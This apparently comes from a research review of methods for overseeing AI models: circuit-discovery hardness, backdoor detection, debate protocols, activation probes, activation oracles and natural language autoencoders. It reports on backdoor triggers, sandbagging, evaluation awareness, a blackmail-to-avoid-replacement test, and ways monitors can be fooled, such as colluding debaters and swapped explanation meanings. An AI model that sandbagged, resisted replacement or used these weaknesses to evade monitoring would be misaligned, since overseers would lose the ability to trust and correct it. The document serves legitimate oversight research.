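Many researchers try to explain a behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a part of the network that reproduces the behaviour when everything else is held at fixed values. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of this search are intractable for multilayer networks, and that many remain so even if an approximate answer is enough. Even checking an empty circuit can be hard. If a network encodes a logical formula, checking whether an empty circuit that always outputs "no" matches it on every input means determining whether the formula has no solution.

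Some weaker goals take little computation to achieve. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) compares four senses in which a circuit can be minimal, using a toy network that takes the exclusive-or of six components. Component 1 outputs $x_2$, components 2 and 3 output $x_1$, components 4 and 5 output the exclusive-or of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and component 6 always outputs 0. Components 2 and 3 cancel, as do 4 and 5, so the network outputs $x_2$.

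| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some component breaks the match | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | 1 |

Adolfi and colleagues introduced the quasi-minimal circuit and found a fast search for one. Suppose the whole network matches the behaviour and the empty circuit doesn't. If we remove 1,000 components one after another, the match must break at some point, and repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about ten checks. Finding a locally minimal circuit can take on the order of a million checks. However, the quasi-minimal circuit may be a poor explanation. In the toy network, the search returns a circuit with five components when one would be enough.

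Each check can also take a lot of computation. Hadad and colleagues wanted circuits that match the network on every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of an image. They connected the network and a copy of the circuit to a shared input, then used a verification program to prove a limit on the difference between the two outputs. The method worked on vision networks that are standard test cases for such programs. Circuits found in the usual way, by testing a sample of inputs, could stop matching the network after infinitesimal changes to the image.

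For language models, the guarantees so far cover one layer at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied the small networks that researchers often read in place of a model's own neurons. The best known is the *sparse autoencoder*, which learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active "features", each with a human-readable label. Replacing one word with a synonym left only about 11 of the 20 strongest features in GPT-2's autoencoders in the top 20, on average across layers. In the newer Gemma 2 2B, 17 or 18 remained.

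Ladner and Althoff then computed a guaranteed limit on an autoencoder's error across a whole region of activations around a sentence. Retraining the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer with this limit in mind reduced the limit by about 90%. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive a change of wording. GPT-2 itself may be part of the cause, since its next-word prediction changed for 21% of the one-word substitutions. Their verifier can't yet follow a region of inputs through the whole model, so they had to build the region separately at each layer.

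### What worst-case hardness shows

If no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, then every fast method of explaining networks fails on some networks, but these may not include any that people train. SAT solvers routinely solve industrial logic problems with huge numbers of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete. Hardness also describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, so an overseer can learn little from it about how much work one particular network requires.

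Cryptography needs a stronger kind of hardness. A one-way function has to be hard to invert on nearly all random inputs, whereas an NP-complete problem may be hard only in rare cases. The argument about the unreadable label is therefore stronger where it applies, but it applies only if someone deliberately built such a network or training somehow produced one. An overseer has more reason to worry about worst cases when an adversary can look for them than when they would arise only by accident.

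Hardness assumptions can also turn out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about the running times of well-studied problems, though it lowered the exponents only from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP.

### Detecting a planted rare behaviour

An overseer who can't understand a whole network may still be able to judge one input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker alters a function so that its answer changes on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which, so a random guess is right half the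 time. The defender has a complete description of the function it receives and can also see that function's answers on random inputs.

For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(\text{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where VC is the VC dimension of the class of functions and $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. For the previous section's linear probes, with a VC dimension of 4,097, an alteration that affects one input in a million gives a product of about 0.004, and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one input in 1,000, the product is above 4 and the formula may promise nothing better than guessing.

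The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class, so without computational limits, detection is about as hard as learning. A defender who can learn the original function from other inputs can predict its answer on the input being checked and compare that with the answer the model gave.

With a polynomial time limit, detection becomes strictly easier than learning. Christiano and colleagues prove that efficient detection is possible for every efficiently learnable class, and also for some classes that are not efficiently learnable. One natural class that allows efficient detection is polynomial-size decision trees with uniformly random inputs, where detection takes only as long as running the tree once. Under cryptographic assumptions, they also prove that no efficient detection method works for sufficiently rich classes, such as all functions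 computable by polynomial-size circuits.

Large neural networks are closer to the rich classes than to decision trees, but the impossibility result concerns the worst functions in a class. The positive results require a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose both the trigger and the original function could make the two cases look identical to the defender.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result, under cryptographic assumptions, about monitors weaker than the model. For some language models, possibly contrived ones, no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones while running much faster than the model.

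### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center is working on the assumption that networks with surprising behaviour have structure that explains it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed an informal version of this idea for mathematics, that an apparently outrageous coincidence always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, mathematicians would expect to find out why. In 2023 the centre turned the idea into a precise conjecture, which it sets out in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

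The conjecture concerns *reversible circuits*, which are built from logic gates that each have an inverse, so different inputs always give different outputs. Let $C$ be a reversible circuit that turns $3n$ bits into $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros. The conjecture says that there is a polynomial-time program $V$, which takes a circuit $C$ and an *advice string* $\pi$, such that:

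- if $C$ has the property $P(C)$, then $V$ accepts it (outputs 1) when given the right $\pi$, whose length is at most polynomial in the size of $C$;
- if someone picks a reversible circuit at random, there is a 99% chance that $V$ rejects it whatever advice of that length comes with it.

To see why $P(C)$ would be a coincidence, treat $C$ as a random shuffling of all the strings of $3n$ bits. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of giving an output that does too. The chance that none of them does is roughly

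$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n=10$, this probability is about one in $10^{445}$. A circuit that has the property presumably has it for a reason. For example, the circuit that flips every bit has it because it turns the final zeros into ones. The advice string contains the reason, and $V$ checks that it is a good one.

The advice is weaker than a proof. A circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having the property, so $V$ may have to accept this structure as a sufficient reason even for circuits that lack the property. $V$ only has to reject nearly all circuits that have no relevant structure.

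If $V$ had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which the centre and most complexity theorists believe is false. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one of the centre's researchers says that many theoretical computer scientists think the 99% version is false too. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily strong versions of itself. A sceptic could take that as a reason to doubt the conjecture.

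The conjecture might also be true for an uninteresting reason. An earlier version was about checking whether a circuit with a single output bit always outputs 1. A program could pass that test without any advice by trying a few random inputs. The centre also proved a version about counting triangles in networks of points, but decided that the setting was too simple for the result to reveal much about circuits. A similarly simple trick may be enough to make the current version true.

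### Explanations that only an algorithm can use

Most interpretability research aims for explanations that people can understand. The Alignment Research Center doesn't think this will be possible for everything that matters in a large network. In *Competing with sampling*, it describes explanations in a formal language that could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The overseer would run a program that uses the explanation to estimate a quantity such as how often the model would cause a catastrophe.

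The centre gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then $10^{-18}$, so observing one would take about $10^{18}$ random trials. Someone who knew about the three conditions could instead estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million trials in all.

The centre's goal since 2025 has been the *matching sampling principle*, which says that a program with the right explanation can do at least as well as random trials. Let $M_\theta(c,x)$ be a network with weights $\theta$, where $c$ is a context and $x$ is the rest of the input. For every kind of network there should be an estimator $G$, and for all weights an explanation $\pi$ not much longer than the weights, with

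$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

The right-hand side is the error from averaging $1/\varepsilon^2$ random trials, and $G$ can run for only about as long as those trials would take. Without the context, $\pi$ could simply contain the answer.

$G$ also has to be "mechanistic", a word that the centre has not been able to define. Roughly, $G$ must never assume that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose the explanation suggests an average output of 0, and $G$ tries 100 of the $2^n$ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. It should estimate the average as $100/2^n$, not 1. This makes sense for a model that may behave well only when someone is testing it, though it seems perverse for an ordinary program.

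Researchers have made progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) derives the distribution of each layer's activations from that of the previous layer, without running the network on any inputs. For example, if a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with 0, its mean output is about 0.40. The full method also tracks how neurons vary together, in as much detail as the available compute allows.

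For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, they prove that the best version reaches a given small error about $n$ times faster than random trials, once the network is wide enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used standard ones. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their methods beat random trials across budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. The advantage was larger for rarer events, which an overseer can't find by testing.

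Trained networks are much harder, because training creates structure that random weights don't have. The methods also get worse as networks get deeper. The Alignment Research Center and the competition platform AIcrowd have launched a contest to improve them, still on random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. In *A Mike's-Eye View*, a researcher at the center writes that the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which structure has to be found and used, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

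Another objection is that some of what a model does has no explanation inside the model. It completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because of a fact about the world. If the explanation can take such facts as given, it might also take "this model behaves well when asked to" as given, which would defeat the purpose. The centre proposes using samples to learn facts about the data, but not to justify any claim about the model's own computation. Its reason is that training may have shaped the model to look good, whereas nobody has shaped the world to fool the overseer. The distinction is sensible, but the same researcher says the group has spent very little time on how to apply it.

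In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the centre in 2026, says he thinks it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding these explanations is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that the centre reaches its most ambitious goals in time. For an overseer, how hard the explanations are to find matters more than whether they exist, since the no-coincidence conjecture would guarantee only that good advice exists.

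### Checking a helper that knows more

An overseer might get advice from a stronger AI model, but it would need a way to check that advice, which the matching sampling principle doesn't provide. The Alignment Research Center expects to build each explanation with its own program during training, so it doesn't require $G$ to detect false explanations. A version with checkable explanations would have to allow a running time longer by a factor of the length of the weights, and the centre doubts that this would be practical.

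An overseer can sometimes easily check a helper's answer. In the example of the unreadable label, a helper that knows $x$ can give it to the overseer, who computes $f(x)$, sees that it matches the activations and works out the label. Likewise, to show that some change to the input alters a network's classification, a helper can name the change. It's harder to show that no such change exists, and there may be no short proof.

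*Interactive proofs* avoid this problem by letting the overseer ask random questions. In the *sum-check protocol*, from around 1990, a powerful prover convinces a weak verifier that the prover's count is correct. Take the exclusive-or again, where $g(a,b)=a+b-2ab$ equals 1 when the expert and the model disagree. They disagree in two of the four cases, but suppose the prover claims three. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101.

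1. The verifier asks for the sum over $b$, with $a$ left as an unknown $X$. The true answer is $g(X,0)+g(X,1)=1$. Its values at $X=0$ and $X=1$ add up to 2, so the prover has to lie, perhaps by sending $X+1$, whose values add up to 3.
2. The verifier picks a random number for $X$, say 7. The prover is now committed to the claim that $g(7,0)+g(7,1)=8$, when the true sum is 1.
3. The verifier asks for $g(7,Y)$ with $b$ left as an unknown $Y$. The true answer is $7-13Y$, but the prover must send a different line, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8.
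4. The verifier picks a random number for $Y$, computes $g(7,Y)$ itself and compares.

Two different lines cross at most once, so a lying prover escapes detection with probability at most 1/101 in each round, or about 2% overall. With 100 inputs, the verifier needs 100 rounds instead of $2^{100}$ additions, though it also needs a prime larger than 101 to keep the chance of escape small. The same method works for the counting question that Barceló and colleagues found hard, once someone rewrites the network as a formula. A count of zero proves that no input has the property.

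However, an honest prover may have to add up all $2^{100}$ terms, which no AI model can do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), where two AI models argue opposite sides in front of a weak judge. In the simplest form, one debater writes out every step of a long computation and the other points to a step it says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs little more time than the computation takes, even if its opponent has exponentially more.

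One reason debate suits activations is that every step in running a network is simple arithmetic on known numbers. An overseer who can run the model once doesn't need help with a single run, but might want to know how often a hint changes the answer over ten million reruns. One debater could report the results, and the other could dispute a single multiplication. This works only if the overseer has the true weights and inputs, so that both debaters are arguing about the same network.

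The question must also be one that a computation can settle. No computation can settle "Does the model trust the expert?" until somebody defines trust in terms of activations, and debate can't correct a bad definition. Sutter and colleagues found reversible maps that match the activations of many untrained networks to an algorithm. If the existence of such a map is enough to say that a network runs the algorithm, two honest debaters would have to agree that those untrained networks run it.

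The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw in a false argument. When the debaters split a claim into smaller claims instead of single computing steps, a dishonest debater can choose the smaller claims so that one must be false but no one can feasibly tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives a protocol in which the honest side needs only about as much computing power as its opponent. The protocol requires the conclusion to be stable, meaning that small errors in judging the smaller claims don't overturn it. Nobody has shown that arguments about a language model's activations meet this condition.

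Finally, at least one debater has to try to expose the other's mistakes. If both are copies of the monitored model, they may have the same incentive to hide something, and then neither will point out the false step.

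## Experiments on what activations add to the text

As the first section explained, an overseer with a model's weights and unlimited computing power could work out everything in its activations from the text. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, puts this into a formula and works out when activations can still add something to a transcript. Let $T$ be the transcript so far, $\theta$ the weights, and $H$ the activations at every layer and position. Then $H = f(\theta, T)$. It is also possible to recover $T$ from $H$, because the first layer gives each token its own vector. So for any property $Y$,

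$$I(Y;H\,|\,\theta) = I(Y;T\,|\,\theta).$$

The equation can fail for a monitor that doesn't know the weights. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two models an overseer receives, one of them trained to do badly on chemistry questions. If both give the same answer to a history question, the transcript holds 0 bits about which model wrote it, but the activations may differ and could hold the full bit.

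Most overseers who can read activations also have the weights, but they can't tell from billions of numbers how the model is disposed to behave. Activations save them work because the model has already processed the text, and the resulting activations reflect dispositions that would be very hard to find in the weights directly.

Denamganaï separates facts determined by the transcript, such as the topic of a question, from facts about the model's processing, such as whether a hint caused its answer. For a monitor with unlimited computing power, adding activations to the transcript can help only with facts about processing. A monitor with limited computing power might benefit on both kinds of fact, so experiments are needed to measure how much activations help.

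### Running the same conversation again

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a monitor needs the activations from the run that produced the answer. In the main task, a model reads an anecdote from an online forum and judges whether its author was in the wrong, answering only A or B. The user adds a hint, such as "I think the author is in the wrong". The monitor sees only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, and predicts whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The labels come from a second run with the hint removed.

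The monitor is the monitored model itself plus a small set of extra weights, which switch on only after the conversation ends. It then answers yes or no to a follow-up question about whether the answer would have changed. It can draw on every layer and position, so a bad choice of layer can't explain a poor score. As a check, Oldfield and colleagues added a fixed random vector to one layer of Qwen3-14B or subtracted it. Trained monitors could distinguish the two cases, although the text contained no clue.

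They then trained separate monitors on three altered versions of each conversation. In the paraphrased version, another language model had reworded the anecdote. The reformatted version kept the exact words but put the whole conversation in a single user message, with tags marking who wrote what. The replayed version kept the words and the format but added an opening instruction stating that this was a replay of an earlier run. All the monitors had to predict the original run's label. The table gives the AUROC for each.

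| What the monitor uses | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replayed conversation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Reformatted conversation | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities only | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The model's own untrained reply | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

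The original activations beat the best altered version by 0.004 to 0.014, depending on the model. The advantage was consistent across five training runs for three of the models, but for Gemma 4 12B the 95% interval included zero.

The answer probabilities are a simple but strong baseline. The score is the log-probability of the other answer minus that of the hinted answer, both taken from the original run. If the hinted answer was only slightly more likely, the model would probably have given the other one without the hint.

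The baseline is less reliable on a second task, where the model decides whether to accept a proposed code change and the retrieved file contains a planted instruction to accept it. For Qwen3-14B, the answer probabilities scored 0.56 and the original activations scored 0.94. For Gemma 4 12B, the scores were 0.82 and 0.80, a difference within the margin of error. Oldfield and colleagues tested only the two smaller models on this task, because the larger ones accepted nearly everything or rejected nearly everything.

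The experiment shows that an overseer with the weights and the transcript can get nearly the full benefit of the activations by running the text through the model again, even in a slightly different context. Oldfield and colleagues had recomputed the "original" activations from the recorded tokens, and monitors trained during the live run did almost exactly as well. An overseer who has the exact tokens therefore loses little by not saving the activations, apart from the compute for another run. The experiment doesn't compare activations with text alone, because all the trained monitors read the monitored model's activations.

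The original activations mattered more where the model's behaviour was unstable. In 13% to 18% of test cases, paraphrasing the anecdote changed the label because the model's answer without the hint changed, although it followed the hint under both wordings. Every method did worse on these cases. The answer probabilities scored up to 0.275 lower than on the rest, while the original activations still had the highest average for every model, often with a larger lead than before. In these cases the model was probably close to choosing a different answer, so small details of the computation could change the result. There are so few of these cases that an average over all cases hides the difference.

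Original activations also helped when the monitor saw only a run without a hint and had to predict whether adding one would change the answer. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know where the advantage comes from in either case.

### Text cues and output confidence

A probe that reads activations may still be relying on the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as those in the system prompt or chain of thought, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points out of 100. Researchers already filter such tokens when testing monitors that read text, so comparing these monitors with a probe tested without filtering unfairly favours the probe.

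The study also trained models to show the behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. An overseer would most want help from the activations in cases like these, but the sandbagging score is close to guessing. A stronger probe might have done better.

*The Illusion of Intent*, another ICML abstract, reports a larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. The researchers conclude that the probes relied on vocabulary rather than intent. But guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC of 0.10 means that a probe ranked harmless requests above malicious ones about 90% of the time, so reversing its scores would give 0.90. The result is therefore good evidence that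 the probes had learned the wrong rule, but it does little to show that the activations lacked the right information.

A prompt's format can also confound a probe. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers have looked for it by training probes to tell test questions from ordinary requests, but test questions usually have a recognisable layout. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied layout and purpose separately, and found that linear probes responded overwhelmingly to layout and failed on free-form prompts.

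A probe that has learned no surface cues may still be measuring the model's confidence. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, trained linear probes to predict a model's loss on each token, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that came next. The probability of the model's top choice is a simpler predictor, and anyone who can see the output probabilities can read it without a probe.

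Carmichael therefore used a *partial correlation*. The method ranks the tokens by probe score, loss, probability of the top choice, and length of the activation vector. It then removes from the probe-score and loss rankings whatever the other two can predict, and correlates what is left. On the smallest GPT-2 model, this lowered the correlation from 0.549 to 0.282, a drop of 49%. The average drop across 13 models from six families was 57.7%. Also controlling for the spread of the output probabilities lowered the smallest GPT-2 model's correlation to 0.196.

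The remaining signal varied widely between models. In the Pythia family, three training runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had a partial correlation of about 0.10, while six other configurations had 0.21 to 0.38. Carmichael treats anything up to 0.15 as too weak to distinguish from noise. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the signal was present early in training, then disappeared while the model's predictions kept improving. Network layout alone can't explain the differences, because Mistral 7B kept the signal and Llama 3.1 8B lost it despite their similar layouts.

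The signal that remains after controlling for confidence has some practical use. When the probe flagged a fifth of the answers on question-answering tasks, it caught errors that confidence had missed. These made up 11% to 13% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and task. But high next-token loss isn't misbehaviour, so the share of the signal that confidence explains, 57.7%, may be different for a deception probe. Controlling for confidence is still relevant there, since Oldfield and colleagues' answer probabilities, which measure confidence, came close to the trained monitors on the forum anecdotes.

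### How activation readers are trained

A probe gives a score for one question. An *activation reader* is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, so an overseer can use it without labelled examples of the behaviour.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers that answer questions. An Activation Oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the monitored model. Its prompt includes a placeholder token and a question. After the second layer, the program takes the activation $h$ that the overseer wants to read, rescales it and adds it to the placeholder's own activation $r$:

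$$r + \|r\|\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

The oracle then writes its answer as usual. Karvonen and colleagues trained it on three kinds of questions with known answers: questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about the text, and questions that ask for the tokens just before or after the activation.

They report that the oracles work well on tasks far from their training data, and that each new kind of training data improved them. In one demonstration, the monitored model had learned a game in which it helps the user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle's output included both the aim of the game and the word, "tree".

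Training on known answers limits a reader to subjects where researchers have answers. A *natural language autoencoder*, which pairs two copies of the monitored model, avoids this limit (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy, the *verbaliser*, turns an activation $h$ into a short explanation $z$. The other, the *reconstructor*, turns $z$ back into an activation, $\text{AR}(z)$. If $z$ captures what was in $h$, then $\text{AR}(z)$ should be close to $h$.

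Copies of the model produce nonsense at first, since they have never seen an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by training both copies on summaries, written by another model, of the text that led up to each activation. Then comes reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to reduce its error. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier training helps to keep the text readable. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

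$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\text{AR}(z)\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The summaries alone give about 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

### What the developers found with them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used the autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' explanations repeatedly mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. The developers therefore suspected faulty training examples and found some in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. This is strong evidence that the tool is useful,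 because they could check their suspicion against the training data.

Researchers also edited explanations to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time.

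Evaluation awareness is harder to check. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, Opus 4.6 declined and did not mention a test in its written reasoning. But the explanations of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can observe whether the model believed this, so the developers checked that such phrases were more common in evaluations than in ordinary use and became rarer when the scenarios were more realistic.

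Both comparisons change the text, so a reader that only reconstructed the prompt could produce the same pattern, much as the evaluation-awareness probes picked up the format. In a third check, which is less open to this objection, the developers changed the model's evaluation awareness by steering its activations, and the explanations again changed as predicted.

The developers acknowledge that the explanations often contain false details, which is a serious weakness. Given a text about Korean historical records, an explanation might name a source the text never mentions. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true, so the developers recommend looking for repeated themes and confirming them by other means. They also say that a language model with the full input would probably do well on the tasks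 they used to track progress during training, so those tasks don't show that the autoencoder has any special access.

In another test, AI agents had to find out why a model was misaligned, and agents with an autoencoder did better than those with the baseline tools. But Denamganaï cites AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, on which tools that only questioned the model did better than tools that read its internals, including Activation Oracles.

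### Answers from the reader's own knowledge

A reader can answer correctly without learning anything special from the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examined two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model without further training. Latent interpretation tuning trains the reader on questions about activations and is the direct ancestor of Activation Oracles.

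Earlier studies had tested these methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same model these questions and the original text, but no activations. Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly on average from the text alone, the same as the trained reader, while Patchscopes got 38%. Ministral 8B answered 68% correctly from the text alone, compared with 61% for the trained reader.

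They also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method roughly matched the trained reader on most tasks. The reader may therefore be recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge, just as a powerful probe might recover two numbers and multiply them itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) acknowledges that the same problem makes the newer readers hard to evaluate.

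To separate the monitored model's knowledge from the reader's, Li and colleagues invented people and taught only the monitored model about them. The trained reader named a person's country correctly 72% of the time when it fitted the person's name, but 3% of the time when the facts were shuffled so that names no longer indicated the country. When both the names and the facts were made up, accuracy was zero for all six attributes.

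In the reverse experiment, only the reader was taught the invented facts. A reader that faithfully described the monitored model should score zero, since that model had not been trained on these people. The trained reader's answers instead matched the invented facts for 12% to 45% of the people, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses may account for some of this, but even the guesses used facts that only the reader had learned.

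This is convincing evidence that readers can substitute their own knowledge, but weaker evidence that they missed something in the activations. When Li and colleagues taught both models about the invented people, a linear probe got only 18% to 38% right, about the same as the trained reader. The monitored model may not recall a person's favourite food until asked about it.

Li and colleagues didn't test natural language autoencoders or the later Activation Oracles. The secret-word demonstration suggests that oracles can sometimes recover facts from a model's weights, and activations could be more useful than a transcript for finding such facts. But if the activations come from a conversation that already contains clues to the word, a good guesser could find it from the text alone. A fair test would give the same clues to a reader without activations.

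### Hints that the explanations leave out

Denamganaï tested the readers on both kinds of fact, starting with facts that can be determined from the transcript. The activations came from running Qwen2.5-7B on 96 conversations from WildChat, a collection of people's chats with ChatGPT. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of what happened, then made false versions by changing one or two claims, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Each monitor ranked the true account against up to eight false ones. A monitor's score is the share of false accounts it ranked below the true one, averaged over conversations.

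False accounts sometimes look false even to someone who knows nothing about the conversation. Denamganaï therefore repeated each test with evidence from a different conversation, which gives a floor for the score, and defined the gain as

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

A language model that read the autoencoder's explanations scored 0.615 against a floor of 0.563, a gain of 12%. It gained 99.7% when it read the transcript. Explanations of Gemma 3 12B gave a gain of about 26%, and an Activation Oracle's answers about Gemma gave 19%.

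The explanations did convey what a conversation was about. The same monitor scored 0.857 when it only had to pick the account of the right conversation from accounts of others. But the explanations conveyed few of the details that separated a true account from a false one. Denamganaï attributes this to the verbaliser's training, which never requires it to rule anything out. Its text only has to help rebuild one activation and is never compared with a false alternative.

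The other test concerns the model's own processing, about which activations could reveal more than the transcript. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, with and without a hint. The hints included a professor's opinion and a grading function that showed the answer. In the "caused" cases, the model switched to the hinted option. Denamganaï paired each of these with a comparison case, in which the same hint pointed to the answer the model had already given without a hint. Both transcripts show a hint naming a letter and the model choosing it, so a reader can distinguish them only by checking the run without the hint.

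Hints in the "caused" cases always pointed to a wrong option, while those in the comparison cases usually pointed to a right one. A monitor that had the correct answers but no information about the model could therefore still reach an AUROC of 0.82 on one of the two sets of questions. Denamganaï also scored the monitors on cases where every hint was wrong, which makes this shortcut useless.

A linear probe on the activation just before the answer had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.72 on the two sets for Qwen, and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. These figures include cases where the shortcut could help. The shortcut couldn't help on questions that Qwen got wrong even without a hint. On those questions, the probe scored 0.84 on one set, but there were so few cases that the 95% interval ran from 0.67 to 0.96.

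None of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. No monitor that read them gained more than 8%. Replacing the explanations with an Activation Oracle's answers didn't help.

This comparison favours the probe over the readers. The probe was trained on labelled examples of this question, while the autoencoder had to mention the hint unprompted in one explanation at one token, although its developers recommend reading many tokens and looking for repeated themes. The oracle was told only "Describe this text.", and Denamganaï used activations from a layer it hadn't been trained on. An oracle asked directly about the hint might do better. Still, the results show that an overseer who doesn't already suspect a hint can't rely on these readers to mention one.

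### Why reconstruction can't certify an explanation

Developers usually judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a monitor will understand the explanations correctly.

Suppose a verbaliser writes "honest" wherever it would have written "deceptive", and the other way round, while its reconstructor swaps the words back before doing anything else. The reconstructions are exactly the same as before, but a person who reads the explanations now believes the opposite of what they used to convey. In general, let $\sigma$ be any reversible relabelling of texts. If the verbaliser $\text{AV}$ applies $\sigma$ and the reconstructor undoes it, then

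$$(\text{AR}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\text{AV}) = \text{AR}\circ\text{AV}.$$

A reconstruction score can't change because it depends only on the combined function, but a monitor's score can change because the monitor reads the text in between and interprets the words in their ordinary sense.

The proof covers every possible pair, including those that training is unlikely to produce. Autoencoders start from ordinary summaries, which makes a wholesale swap of meanings unlikely. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two models weren't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. But this test wouldn't catch a swap that applied to every synonym of "honest".

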